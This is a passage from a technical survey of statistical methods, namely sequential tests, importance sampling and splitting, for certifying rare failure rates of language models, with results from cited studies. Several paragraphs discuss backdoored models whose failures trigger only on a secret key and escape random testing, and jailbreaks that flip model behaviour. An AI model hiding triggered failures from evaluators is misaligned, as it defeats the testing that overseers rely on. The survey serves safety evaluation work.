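| True failure rate p | KL(p, p0) | Smallest possible average number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.144 | 21 |
| 5% | 0.0413 | 73 |
| 2% | 0.00391 | 765 |
| 0.9% | 0.0000523 | 57,300 |
| 0.5% | 0.00155 | 1,940 |
| 0.1% | 0.00674 | 445 |
| 0 | 0.01005 | 298 |

Rejecting a bad model takes few queries because each failure is strong evidence. When the test compares a 10% failure rate with a 1% rate, each failure adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the log-likelihood ratio, which needs to reach only about 3 for a verdict. Certifying a good model takes many more queries because even a model at the 1% threshold passes 99% of the time, so each pass is weak evidence. A pass adds at most 0.01005 to the log-likelihood ratio, whatever lower failure rate the test compares with 1%, so reaching 3 takes at least 299 passes.

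Failure rates near the threshold require the most queries. For p close to p0, KL is about (p − p0)²/(2 × p0 × (1 − p0)), so halving the gap between p and p0 multiplies the minimum number of queries by four. The minimum is 30 times as large for a model with a failure rate of 0.9% as for one with a rate of 0.5%.

A tester who doesn't know p in advance needs slightly more queries. Agrawal and colleagues show that if a test is guaranteed to eventually certify every model below the threshold, however small the gap, its average number of queries must grow faster than 1/KL as the gap shrinks, by a factor of order ln ln(1/KL). Models with smaller gaps have to be certified in later stretches of the run. A model at the threshold has some chance of being certified in each stretch, and the total chance must stay within δ.

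The minimum is lower if the test may sometimes refuse a good model. *Token Complexity of Certifying Stochastic-Oracle Reliability* (Wang, 2026) limits both error rates to ε, which replaces ln(1/δ) with (1 − 2ε) × ln((1 − ε)/ε). At ε = 5%, this is 2.65 instead of 3.00. For a model that fails 0.2% of the time, the minimum is about 550 queries. The SPRT with these settings took about 570 and refused good models less than 5% of the time, so another method could save very few queries.

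Wang's proof lets the tester choose each prompt based on earlier answers, but it assumes a limit on how much any one query can reveal. If the tester knew of a prompt that every bad model fails and every good model passes, there would be no such limit, and one query would be enough to tell whether a model is good or bad.

The bound also matters when the system being tested keeps changing. Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Many Steps into One*, study when an AI agent can safely reuse a stored answer instead of reasoning again. The agent needs about ln(1/δ)/KL checked uses before it can rely on the answer, and must start again when the underlying facts change. For rare questions, the facts change before the agent has collected enough checks. Model updates create the same problem for certificates, since evidence about the old version doesn't count towards the new one without a further assumption.

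### What can lower the number

To certify with fewer clean queries, a tester must rule out, or at least treat as unlikely, a model that fails equally often on every prompt. The table shows how many queries several assumptions would save at a threshold of 1% and δ = 0.05. The last column gives the chance that the shortened test certifies a model that fails 1% of the time on every prompt, which is 0.99 raised to the number of queries.

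| What the tester knows or assumes | Clean queries needed | Chance of certifying the uniform model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 299 | 5% |
| 90% of the prompt distribution is safe | 29 | 75% |
| At least half of all failures fall in a known 5% of prompts | 29 | 75% |
| The failure rate is at least five times higher on a harder distribution | 59 | 55% |
| Half of all models are flawless, and the rest have any failure rate with equal probability | 16 | 85% |
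| Only a fixed pool of 1,000 prompts matters, with one answer each | 238 | 9% |

Proving that part of the input space is safe reduces the number of queries needed. If 90% of the distribution is proven safe, a model that fails on 1% of all prompts must fail on 10% of the rest. The tester can draw prompts only from the rest and rule out a 10% failure rate with 29 clean queries. If the unproven part has a probability of 1% or less, no queries are needed. However, such proofs are hard to obtain because white-box verification doesn't scale to language models. A more realistic way to guarantee safety on part of the input space is a filter that returns a fixed refusal before the prompt reaches the model.

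When a tester compares two versions of a model, some prompts also need no human label. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) considers how to test whether an update changed accuracy by more than a tolerance. If both versions give the same final answer to a prompt, that prompt can't have contributed to a change. If they differ on only 2% of prompts and the tolerance is two percentage points, the tester needs no human labels. Both versions still have to answer the prompts, so this reduces the number of labels but not the number of model calls.

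An automatic judge's confidence can't replace such knowledge. In the same paper, the tester can give a prompt zero chance of being labelled only if its outcome can't be worse than the judge predicts. An answer that the judge is 99% sure is right could still be wrong, so the tester must give it some chance of being checked.

Knowing where failures lie reduces the number of queries by roughly a region's share of failures divided by its share of prompts. If a region contains half of all failures but only 5% of prompts, for example, the reduction is about tenfold. But *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) points out that learning where failures lie requires many examples of failures. Collecting 20 failures by plain sampling from a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts takes about 20,000 queries, while a certificate for a 0.1% threshold takes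 2,995 if none fails. Examples from other models are easier to get, but the tester then has to assume that the new model has the same weak spots.

The data may give no sign that such an assumption is wrong. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, analyse a system with one random input that follows a bell curve around 0 and fails at both extremes. The tester knows about only one extreme and samples around it. Suppose failures occur above 3 and below −2, and the tester samples around 3. The true failure probability is 2.4%, but the estimate settles near 0.13% with a small error bar, because only about three draws in ten million fall below −2.

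Arief and colleagues recover a guarantee by assuming that any input more extreme than a failing one also fails. This is plausible in a driving test, where a shorter gap to the next car is always more dangerous, but prompts have no such natural order.

*Knowing how failures come about.* Some harms require several steps, which a tester can examine separately. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalyse a published test in which two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models attempted a four-step task related to an AI spreading itself, where success is the harmful event. Each model failed all ten attempts at every step. Under their assumptions, each model's 40 failed attempts limit its chance of completing all four steps in a row to about 1 in 16,600 at 97.5% confidence. Establishing the same limit by testing only the whole task would take about 61,000 failed attempts.

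This large saving depends on a condition that the test doesn't check: whatever has happened before, the agent must never be more likely to pass a step in use than when it starts from the tester's prepared state. If a hidden common cause makes the agent able to do either all four steps or none, an agent that passes one step is certain to pass the rest. The same 40 failures then show only that the agent completes the task less than 8.8% of the time.

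A tester could use difficult prompts, show that the model fails on less than 5% of them, and conclude that it fails on less than 1% of ordinary ones. This takes 59 queries with no failures, but it assumes that the model fails at least five times as often on the difficult prompts. A model trained to handle exactly those prompts may fail on them less often than on ordinary ones. The tester can always report only the result for the difficult prompts, but that certifies a weaker threshold on different prompts.

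A tester whose prior is that half of all models are flawless reaches 95% posterior confidence after 16 queries without a failure. As with the Bayesian stopping rules, δ then no longer bounds the error probability for each model.

If only 1,000 prompts matter and each has one fixed answer, the tester can sample without replacement, so every clean result removes a prompt that might have failed. Showing that at most 10 of the 1,000 fail takes 238 clean queries. For a pool of 10,000 prompts, the same 1% limit takes 291. The certificate covers only the recorded answers to the prompts in the pool, so it gives no guarantee about new prompts from the same source.

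### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

A real language model can be expected to fail more often on some prompts than on others. In the bias tests by Chaudhary and colleagues, using jailbreaks instead of random tokens turned Mistral-7B from mostly unbiased to mostly biased. A tester who tries known jailbreaks will usually find failures much sooner than one who samples at random.

That is a good reason to search for failures, but a certificate depends on what the tester can conclude when the search finds none. A model may resist every known jailbreak because it is safe in general or because its developers trained it on the same list. In the second case, the remaining failures are those nobody thought to look for, and the tester can predict them no better than the failures in Srivastava's construction.

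Someone can also hide failures on purpose. Srivastava describes a model that fails only when two parts of a prompt match under a secret cryptographic function. Random test prompts almost never match, but someone with the key can make every prompt match. A tester with realistic computing power cannot find a match without the key or another way to compute the function. A certificate for the test distribution would be true, since p is nearly zero there, but it would not protect against prompts from the person with the key.

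Srivastava leaves open whether adaptive testing beats plain sampling on less extreme classes of models. Clever prompt selection could therefore still reduce the number of clean queries, but the limit means that any such reduction depends on an assumption about which models are possible. The certificate should state this assumption along with D, J, p0 and δ.

A tester who only partly trusts such a claim can draw some prompts from the suspected region and the rest from D. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses this approach, called a *defensive mixture*, to certify sets of starting states for a system. With a half-and-half split, failures outside the suspected region come up half as often as under D. If the tester assumes nothing about where failures lie, certifying a 1% threshold then takes 598 clean queries instead of 299. But if the suspicion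 is right, the tester finds a bad model's failures sooner. For example, if a model fails on 2% of prompts and half of its failures lie in a suspected 5% of them, the first failure comes after about 9 queries on average with the mixture, compared with 50 under D.

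## Importance sampling of rare failures

A tester who samples mostly from a suspected region finds failures sooner, but the failure rate in that sample is not p, because the sample contains too many suspicious cases. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each failure. It can reduce the number of queries needed to estimate a one-in-a-million failure rate from a hundred million to a thousand. Certifying such a rate is much harder, because the estimate can be far too low with no sign of it in the data.

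### The weighted estimate

Let D(x) be the probability of a case x under the target distribution and Q(x) its probability under the proposal distribution. F(x) is 1 if the case fails and 0 if it passes. The importance weight is w(x) = D(x)/Q(x), and after n draws from the proposal the estimate is

> estimate of p = (1/n) × Σ w(x) × F(x), summed over the n draws.

If the proposal makes a failure 100 times more likely, that failure counts as one-hundredth of a failure. The average of w(x) × F(x) over the proposal is

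> Σ Q(x) × (D(x)/Q(x)) × F(x) = Σ D(x) × F(x) = p,

so the estimate is unbiased. Q cancels only where Q(x) is above zero, so the proposal must be able to produce every failure that the target distribution can produce.

The variance of the estimate is

> (1/n) × [Σ D(x)² × F(x) / Q(x) − p²].

The ideal proposal, Q(x) = D(x) × F(x)/p, draws only failures, in the same proportions as the target distribution. Every draw then has a weight of exactly p, so a single draw gives the right answer. Nobody can build this proposal without already knowing p and every failure, but it shows what to aim for. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, write the variance in a form that separates the two requirements. If a share r of the proposal's draws fail, then

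> variance / p² = (1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + C/r],

where C measures how unevenly the proposal raises the probabilities of different failures. C is zero if it raises them all by the same factor. A good proposal therefore fails often and keeps the failures in their original proportions. These aims conflict, because the easiest way to make a model fail often is to make it fail in one particular way.

### Sampling prompts and sampling answers

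Whether a language model fails can depend on both the prompt it receives and the answer it samples. Importance sampling can change the distribution of prompts or the distribution of answers, and these require different kinds of access.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) changes the distribution of prompts. The weight is then the prompt's probability under D divided by its probability under the proposal, so the tester must be able to calculate both. Wu and Hilton could do this because they built each prompt from tokens (words or pieces of words) drawn independently from known distributions. There is no formula for the probability of a prompt that a real user writes. A tester can run the test with only an interface to the model, but Wu and Hilton also used the model's internal parameters to find good proposals.

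The other approach keeps the prompt fixed and changes how answers are generated. A second model writes the answer. For each token, the target model's probability is divided by the second model's, and the product of these ratios is the answer's weight. Yang and colleagues use this approach, as do Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, and Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. In all three, the second model is a version of the target model that fails more often. The first two methods need the target model's parameters to create it. Reichherzer and colleagues need the full token probabilities of two versions of the model, from before and after some safety training. None of the three works with an interface that returns only text.

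The weights vary more for long answers, because small differences at each token multiply. Suppose the ratio of the two models' probabilities varies at random by about 10% from one token to the next. If the logarithms of the ratios roughly follow a bell curve, the average squared weight grows by a factor of e^(0.01 × T) over T tokens, which is about 7 for 200 tokens and about 22,000 for 1,000 tokens. The number of draws needed grows roughly in proportion to this factor.

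Sampling answers more efficiently also solves only part of the certification problem. A failure probability p of 1 in 10,000 could mean that every prompt fails once in 10,000 answers, in which case the tester can estimate p from a few prompts with a suitable proposal distribution. It could also mean that one prompt in 10,000 always fails and the others never do. Better answer sampling doesn't help then, because the tester first has to draw a prompt that fails.

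Real models are somewhere in between. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to defeat the safety training. For one hateful request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. An accurate estimate for one prompt can therefore be a poor predictor of the failure rate for other prompts, even those with the same meaning.

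### One failure mode, then two

Suppose a model fails once in a million cases, and a proposal distribution raises the failure rate to one in ten without changing the relative probabilities of the failures. Every failure then has a weight of 10^-6/10^-1 = 10^-5. In 1,000 draws, the tester sees about 100 failures, and the estimate is 100 × 10^-5/1,000 = 10^-6. With C = 0, r = 0.1 and n = 1,000, the formula gives a relative error of √(9/1,000), or about 9.5%. Plain sampling also needs about 100 failures for this precision, which takes about 100 million queries.

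If the model also has a second way of failing, again with a probability of one in a million, the true failure rate is two in a million. Suppose the proposal produces this second failure only once in a billion draws. A tester who makes 1,000 draws will then miss it in 999,999 of every million runs. The estimate will still be about one in a million, half the true rate, and the error bar will still be about 10%.

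The estimate remains unbiased because one run in a million does include the second kind of failure. Its weight in that run is 10^-6/10^-9 = 1,000, which adds 1,000/1,000 = 1 to the estimate, giving an estimated failure rate of about 100%. The average over all runs is correct, but no single run comes close to it. The true standard error is about 0.001, roughly 10,000 times the value estimated from the data. Owen (2018), in a set of lecture slides titled *Monte Carlo*, warns that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance. For answers of limited length, as here, the variance is finite but can still be too large for the estimate to be reliable.

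More draws from the same proposal make the error bar more misleading. After a million draws, it is down to 0.3%, but in 999 of 1,000 runs the estimate is still half the true rate.

The usual diagnostics don't detect the missing mode either. One is the *effective sample size*, (Σw)²/Σw², which drops when a few draws carry most of the weight. In the example, all the observed failures have the same weight, so 100 failures have an effective sample size of 100, the maximum. Another is to check that the weights of all draws, including passes, average close to 1, but the missing mode changes that average by only one part in a million. Yang and colleagues give a small artificial example in which the proposal concentrates on one side of the failure region. Most batches of draws miss the other side, so the estimated unevenness of the weights is far below its true value. They state that the observed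 weights can't be used to certify that the proposal covers all the failures.

### What an upper bound needs

A certificate needs an upper bound on p, and the example shows why the usual error bar can't provide one. The error bar is based only on the weights the tester has seen, while the largest weights belong to the failures the proposal is least likely to produce. Most runs therefore underestimate p, which makes the model look safer than it is.

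The tester can fix this by limiting the weights in advance. If no weight can be larger than W, then w(x) × F(x)/W is always between 0 and 1 and has an average of p/W. The tester can then apply any valid bound for scores in that range, including the betting tests.

The defensive mixture from the previous section provides such a limit, as Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, pointed out. If each case comes from D with probability α and otherwise from Q, the weight becomes

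> w(x) = D(x) / [α × D(x) + (1 − α) × Q(x)] ≤ 1/α.

The table's third column gives the relative error in the example with one failure mode. The last column gives the number of failure-free draws needed to certify a 1% threshold at δ = 0.05 without assuming anything about where failures lie.

| Share α drawn from D | Largest possible weight | Relative error after 1,000 draws | Clean draws to certify 1% |
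|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no fixed limit | 9.5% | no number is enough |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10% | 2,995 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 14% | 598 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 31% | 332 |
| 1 (plain sampling) | 1 | about 3,200% | 299 |

A defensive mixture with α = 0.1 protects the estimate from extreme weights while hardly raising the error. A failure from the missed mode would have a weight of 10 instead of 1,000. But the mixture doesn't find that mode much faster. Only about 100 of the 1,000 draws come from D, so the chance of seeing the mode is about 1 in 10,000, and nearly every run still produces an estimate of half the true rate.

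For certification, every mixture does worse than plain sampling. With the same 1,000 draws and α = 0.1, the estimate is one in a million, but no valid method can reliably give a 95% upper bound below about 3%, because the 100 or so draws from D could have missed an unknown kind of failure with a probability of 3%. By comparison, 1,000 plain queries without a failure give a bound of 0.3%. This is the same worst-case limit as in the previous section. The weights average 1 under the proposal, so W can't be less than 1.

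The mixture also has to apply to whole answers. Angell and colleagues instead mix the two models at every token, which ensures that the proposal can produce any answer the target can. But the limit of 1/α then applies to each token separately, so the limit for an answer of T tokens is (1/α)^T. With α = 0.5 and 50 tokens, that is about 10^15, too large for a useful bound. Choosing one of the two models at random before each answer would keep the limit at 2 and need no extra access, since the tester already has both models' probabilities for every answer.

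An upper bound can take far fewer queries if the tester knows that the proposal makes *every* failure at least k times as likely. In the example, k is 100,000 if the first failure mode is the only one. To show that the failure rate is below two in a million, the tester then only has to show that it is below 20% under the proposal. Fewer than 100 draws are enough for an 80% chance of certifying the model, compared with nearly 10 million plain queries. This reduction depends entirely on there being no second mode, which the tester can't check from the draws.

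Arief and colleagues' guarantee also depends on an assumption about where failures lie. They show that even when this assumption holds, other methods can underestimate the failure rate without warning. One is the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly refits the proposal distribution to the most promising samples so far. Their own bound comes closer to the true rate when they find samples near the edge of the failure region.

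Importance sampling can give a guaranteed *lower* bound on p without any limit on the weights. The weighted estimate is never negative and has an expected value of p, so the chance that it reaches 20 times p is at most 5%. With 95% confidence, p is therefore at least one-twentieth of the estimate. A betting test on the weighted results gives a tighter bound, and in the example it would typically show that p is more than half the estimate. Missed failures can only make p higher, so they don't invalidate the bound. Importance sampling can thus justify refusing a certificate with far fewer queries than it needs to justify issuing one.

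### Tests against known failure rates

To check the estimates' accuracy, researchers need events that are very rare but have a known probability. Wu and Hilton measured such probabilities by running small models, with one, two and four layers, on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random prompts. A "failure" meant that the model ranked one particular token as the most likely next token. They tested eight kinds of prompt, such as random strings of English words or pieces of Python code, and for each kind chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5.

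Each method had a budget of about 2^16 model calls, too few for plain sampling to find most of these events even once. One of Wu and Hilton's two importance-sampling methods samples tokens more often if they push the model towards the target, treating each position in the prompt separately. It did best on the one-layer model. The other method takes a random walk through prompts, changing one token at a time, so it can find combinations of tokens that work together. It did best on the four-layer model.

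The better method had a typical error of a factor of about 4 to 6, depending on the model, measured as the root-mean-square error of the logarithm and converted back to a factor. A single best guess for all the targets, used as a stand-in for plain sampling, had a typical error of a factor of about 13 to 14. The better method therefore improves on plain sampling at the same budget, but a factor of five is still a large error for deciding whether a model meets a threshold.

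Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that the published errors are also lower than a tester could expect. For the rarest targets, importance sampling often found no prompt that produced the target, so it returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton's main measure of error is undefined at zero, so they adjusted each method's results with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of the other targets. This turned the zeros into small positive numbers. A tester working with a real model can't make this adjustment because the true probabilities are unknown.

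Wu and Hilton acknowledge that their importance-sampling methods don't work when the prompts that cause failures are too hard to find. Their example, like Srivastava's, uses a hash function, where the probability of a chosen output is easy to state but nobody can find an input that produces it. Their methods give estimates without guaranteed bounds.

Yang and colleagues' method, Iterative Unalignment, had much larger savings when they tested it in September 2026 on GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and a version of Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion. They kept the prompt fixed. In most of the 319 events, a certain word or word piece appeared in the next 10 to 50 tokens. The rarest events had probabilities near 10^-9.

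The true probabilities were estimated without waiting for the events to happen. At every step of an ordinary continuation, the model assigns some probability to the target token, even if it then picks another. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears gives an unbiased estimate from every continuation. For the rarest events in the main tests, the reference values had a relative error of about 1%. This works because the event is just the appearance of one token. It would not work for a failure that a judge can recognise only in the finished answer, so the importance-sampling method used only whether the event occurred.

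Yang and colleagues required 95% of repeated estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true probability. To meet this requirement for events with probabilities between 10^-8 and 10^-7 in 50-token continuations, their method needed about 1,103 samples on average, while plain sampling needed about 92 million, or roughly 3/p for an event of probability p, as in the rule of three. Their method also used 38,400 samples per event to prepare the proposal distribution. Including this preparation, it took about 1/950 of the computing time of plain sampling.

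The saving disappears when failures are more common, because preparation takes about the same amount of compute for every event. The next table covers events in which three given words appear in a certain order within ten tokens. The last column gives the compute used by plain sampling divided by the compute used by importance sampling and its preparation.

| True probability | Plain samples | Weighted samples | Overall saving |
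|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 × 10^-3 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 |
| 1.0 × 10^-4 | 28,999 | 256 | 0.42 |
| 3.0 × 10^-5 | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 |
| 5.8 × 10^-6 | 521,040 | 512 | 7.6 |
| 1.3 × 10^-6 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 |

In this test, importance sampling was more efficient overall than plain sampling only for events rarer than somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 33,000. At a few failures per 1,000, plain sampling was about 60 times as efficient. If the three words could appear in any order, importance sampling's largest overall efficiency gain was only about 11-fold, because the proposal then had to cover every order.

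The search for a proposal can miss modes here too, because it follows a signal that rises as the event gets closer. When the event is a single word, the obvious signal is that word's probability, but for a real failure someone has to design a signal that is high for every way the failure can happen. Yang and colleagues note that their method can't recover ways of failing that the signal systematically misses. Their 95% success rate was measured against known probabilities, and a tester who doesn't know the true probability would get only an estimate.

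### Tests on realistic failures

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to harmful answers from five open models with safety training. They took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, and used an automatic judge to assess the answers. Most of the models seemed very safe when judged on one answer per request. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely next token. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

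Angell and colleagues then compared those 10,000 plain samples with 1,000 weighted samples from a more failure-prone version of each model. They used a tenth of the requests to choose this version, then used it for the rest. The two estimates agreed for most requests, and across their experiments they report that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. In smaller tests on flattery and invented facts, it was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, with a larger advantage for rarer behaviours.

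These tests provide little evidence about the very low rates at which importance sampling would be most useful. A harmful answer with a 1 in 1,000 chance appears about ten times in 10,000 samples, which gives a 95% interval from 0.05% to 0.18%. Angell and colleagues left out requests for which the plain samples contained no harmful answer, so the comparison can't show whether estimates far below 1 in 10,000 are right.

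Some of the estimates are far below that. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was 5 × 10^-12, while a close rewording had an estimated chance of 0.15%. The tiny estimate could be correct, but it could also come from a proposal that produces harmful answers in a style the original model would never use and misses the ones the original model would write. The method gives only an estimate, so it can't distinguish these two cases.

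Reichherzer and colleagues (October 2026) had enough plain samples to see this happen. They studied versions of the open model Qwen3-8B that were trained to write secure code. In one task, the model has to write a program that compares two secret codes without its running time revealing anything about them, and it fails if it writes an ordinary comparison. In another set of tasks, it has to write whole functions, which can be insecure in several ways. They checked every program automatically, and the failure rates ranged from about 3% down to a few in 100,000.

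For each case, Reichherzer and colleagues judged 1,024 programs from a more failure-prone version of the model and reweighted the failures. They compared this proposal with one chosen using a larger judged sample. Both worked well on short expressions, where a failure usually takes a single form. The median error was a factor of 1.35 for the first proposal and 1.19 for the second, which needed about four times as many judgements.

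On whole functions, the results depended on how many of the original model's failures also appeared in the failure-prone version's sample. For six of the twelve function tests, the table gives the weighted estimate divided by the rate from plain sampling, with 95% intervals in brackets. A perfect estimate would give a ratio of 1.

| Failure rate from plain sampling | Known failures also in the failure-prone sample | First proposal | Second proposal |
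|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^-4 | 0% | 0.013 (0.008 to 0.020) | 0.016 (0.010 to 0.026) |
| 1.0 × 10^-4 | 0% | 11 (0.19 to 52) | 0.39 (0.18 to 1.05) |
| 8.0 × 10^-5 | 12% | 0.041 (0.021 to 0.091) | 0.055 (0.015 to 0.14) |
| 1.1 × 10^-3 | 61% | 4.6 (0.79 to 13) | 1.6 (0.70 to 3.0) |
| 1.9 × 10^-4 | 97% | 1.08 (0.58 to 1.91) | 0.70 (0.50 to 1.02) |
| 7.2 × 10^-3 | 100% | 0.94 (0.66 to 1.36) | 1.01 (0.74 to 1.42) |

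The first row shows the same problem as the two-mode example, but in real data and with a much larger error. Both proposals gave estimates below 2% of the true rate, with narrow intervals that lay far below it. A tester who took the upper end of either interval as a bound would have certified a failure rate about 40 times too low. The second row shows the rarer outcome, in which the sample includes a failure with a very large weight, raising the estimate to 11 times the true rate.

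In the seven function tests where at least 90% of the known failures also appeared in the failure-prone sample, every weighted estimate was between 0.70 and 1.55 times the true failure rate. However, a tester can't use that percentage to spot unreliable estimates, because calculating it requires a set of the original model's failures, and collecting those by plain sampling takes the many queries that importance sampling was meant to avoid.

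For this reason, Reichherzer and colleagues use reweighting only as a cross-check. Their main estimate extrapolates the failure rate from the failure-prone version back to the original model. This estimate was within a factor of three of the true rate for 37 of the 41 rates they tested, but like reweighting, it gives no guaranteed upper bound.

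## Splitting, guided search and extrapolation

Importance sampling requires finding a proposal distribution that makes failures common. Multilevel splitting instead starts from the original distribution and reaches rare failures in stages, by copying the samples that have come closest to failing. Kahn and Harris described the idea in 1951 for particles passing through a barrier. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) applied it to testing neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*.

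### A chain of less rare events

Splitting needs a *score* that rises as a case gets closer to failure. If the failure is an answer of more than 20,000 tokens, for example, the score can be the answer's length. The tester sets a series of levels L1, L2 and so on up to LK, where reaching LK means failing. A case above one level is also above all the lower ones, so

> p = P(score ≥ L1) × P(score ≥ L2, given score ≥ L1) × … × P(score ≥ LK, given score ≥ LK−1).

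The usual procedure sets the levels as it goes:

1. Draw N cases from the target distribution and score them.
2. Put the next level at the score that the top 10% reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are N cases again.
4. Change each copy in small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it below the level. A further acceptance rule (the *Metropolis-Hastings* rule) keeps the cases in the proportions they have under the target distribution.
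5. Repeat until at least 10% of the cases fail, then multiply the shares from all the stages.

If a share of 0.1 survives each of six stages, the estimated failure probability is 0.1^6 = 10^-6. With N = 1,000, the tester sees about 100 survivors at every stage, whereas 1,000 plain queries would almost certainly show no failure.

In the ideal case, the samples at each stage are independent draws from the right distribution. Each observed share then has a relative variance of (1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × N) = 9/N, and the variances of six stages add up to about 54/N. For N = 1,000, the relative error is 23% from 6,000 samples. Plain sampling needs about 18.5 million queries for the same precision. The number of stages grows with the logarithm of 1/p, and the total number of samples needed for a fixed relative error grows with the square of that logarithm. Going from 10^-6 to 10^-9 therefore multiplies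 the samples needed by 2.25 for ideal splitting and by 1,000 for plain sampling.

The ideal case leaves out the small steps in stage 4, each of which needs a query to check the score. Webb and colleagues used 10,000 samples and 1,000 steps per sample, or about 10 million network evaluations per stage. For a failure probability of 10^-6, that makes about 50 million evaluations, less than a fourfold saving over the 185 million or so that plain sampling needs for the same ideal precision. At 10^-9 the saving is about 1,500-fold, but the method still needs about 80 million evaluations, and a tester could hardly afford that many calls to a large language model.

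The method worked well on small networks. Webb and colleagues tested 500 properties of a network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of the properties could be violated. Splitting found violations of all 172, in about three seconds per property, while plain sampling with 10 billion inputs took about three minutes and missed the eight rarest. Splitting would never end on a property that no input violates, so the program stops and reports zero once its running estimate drops below a chosen minimum. It correctly reported zero for the other 328 properties. However, a report of zero does not prove that a property always holds, and Webb and colleagues warn that violations may lie in a region too small for the method to find.

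### When the score is a poor guide

A model may again have two kinds of failure, each with a probability of one in a million. The score rises gradually towards the first kind, but cases around the second get ordinary scores and small steps never lead to it. A run with N = 1,000 finds the second kind only if one of its first 1,000 draws hits it, which occurs in one run out of 1,000. As with importance sampling, the other 999 runs give about half the true rate, with the usual 23% error bar. In the remaining run, the program copies the draw that hit the second kind at every stage, and the estimate is near one in 1,000, about 500 times too high.

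Splitting does worse than plain sampling when its score is unrelated to failure, because each stage then discards 90% of the samples at random and replaces them with copies of the rest, which carry less information than fresh draws.

### Splitting over prompts

Prompts consist of whole tokens, so it isn't obvious what a small step from one prompt to another would be. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) generates each prompt from 200 random numbers. A fixed formula turns the numbers into 40 tokens, using a small open model's numerical representations of its vocabulary, and the tester takes a small step by changing the numbers slightly. The model under test only has to return answers, so the method also works on closed models.

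For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, a failure was an answer of at least 20,000 tokens. The levels were 878, 1,719, 8,118 and 20,000 tokens. After 3,700 queries, the estimated failure rate was 3.35 × 10^-4, or about one prompt in 3,000. The ideal formula gives a relative error of 17%. Plain sampling would need about 100,000 queries to reach the same error. For GPT-5.4, where the estimate was 1.3%, the same calculation gives only about a 2.5-fold reduction in queries. The real reductions are smaller because each sample is a slightly changed version of the one before, so the samples are not independent.

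Eshra and colleagues compared their estimates with plain sampling in four settings, and in each one the average of five runs fell within the 95% interval from plain sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities they checked. The prompts are strings of tokens that no user would write, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary use. Replacing the small model with another changed some estimates nearly 60-fold, because it changed the prompt distribution.

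### Splitting answers while the model writes them

Answers are easier to split than prompts. Two copies of a half-written answer diverge on their own when the model continues them, so the tester doesn't need small steps. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) split answers using a method from molecular simulation in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*.

The program starts N answers to the same prompt, each with a weight of 1/N. After every few tokens, it sorts the unfinished answers into groups, gives each group about the same number of copies, and divides the group's total weight equally among them. Suppose 1,000 unfinished answers fall into ten groups, and one group contains a single, unusually threatening answer. That answer becomes 100 copies, each with a weight of 0.00001 instead of 0.001. The final estimate is the total weight of the finished answers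 that fail. Copying preserves each group's total weight, so the estimate is unbiased even if the program chooses the groups badly.

Bad groups increase the variance. Liu and colleagues estimated how often TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories, continues one opening with a toxic story. They ran each method 40 times, with 14,336 samples per run. The row for plain sampling comes from the binomial distribution.

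| How the program groups unfinished stories | Standard deviation between runs | Runs with an estimate of zero | Efficiency relative to plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 7.0 × 10^-5 | 91% | 0.18 |
| By the toxicity score so far | 4.8 × 10^-5 | 6% | 0.38 |
| By the model's internal activations, later by toxicity score | 2.0 × 10^-5 | 3% | 2.16 |
| No groups (plain sampling) | 2.9 × 10^-5 | 84% | 1 |

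The first few words of a story rarely show how it will end, so the toxicity score alone is a poor guide. The model's activations (its internal numerical states) carry more information about the ending, but only testers with access to the model's internals can use them. Two other ways of using the activations gave efficiencies of 2.02 and 1.01, so using them at best halved the number of samples. The importance-sampling method of Angell and colleagues had a standard deviation of 3.7 × 10^-5 at the same budget, worse than plain sampling. The reference probability of 1.24 × 10^-5 comes from only about 13 toxic stories in a million, too few to show which method's average was closest to the truth.

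In five runs of 1,024 answers each on Llama-3.1-8B, the gain again depended on how rare harmful answers were. For a request about illegal goods, which got a harmful answer 0.25% of the time, the estimates varied by 0.07 percentage points between runs, compared with 0.16 for plain sampling. For a disinformation request, which got a harmful answer 2.6% of the time, they varied by 0.52 points, and plain sampling would have varied by 0.50.

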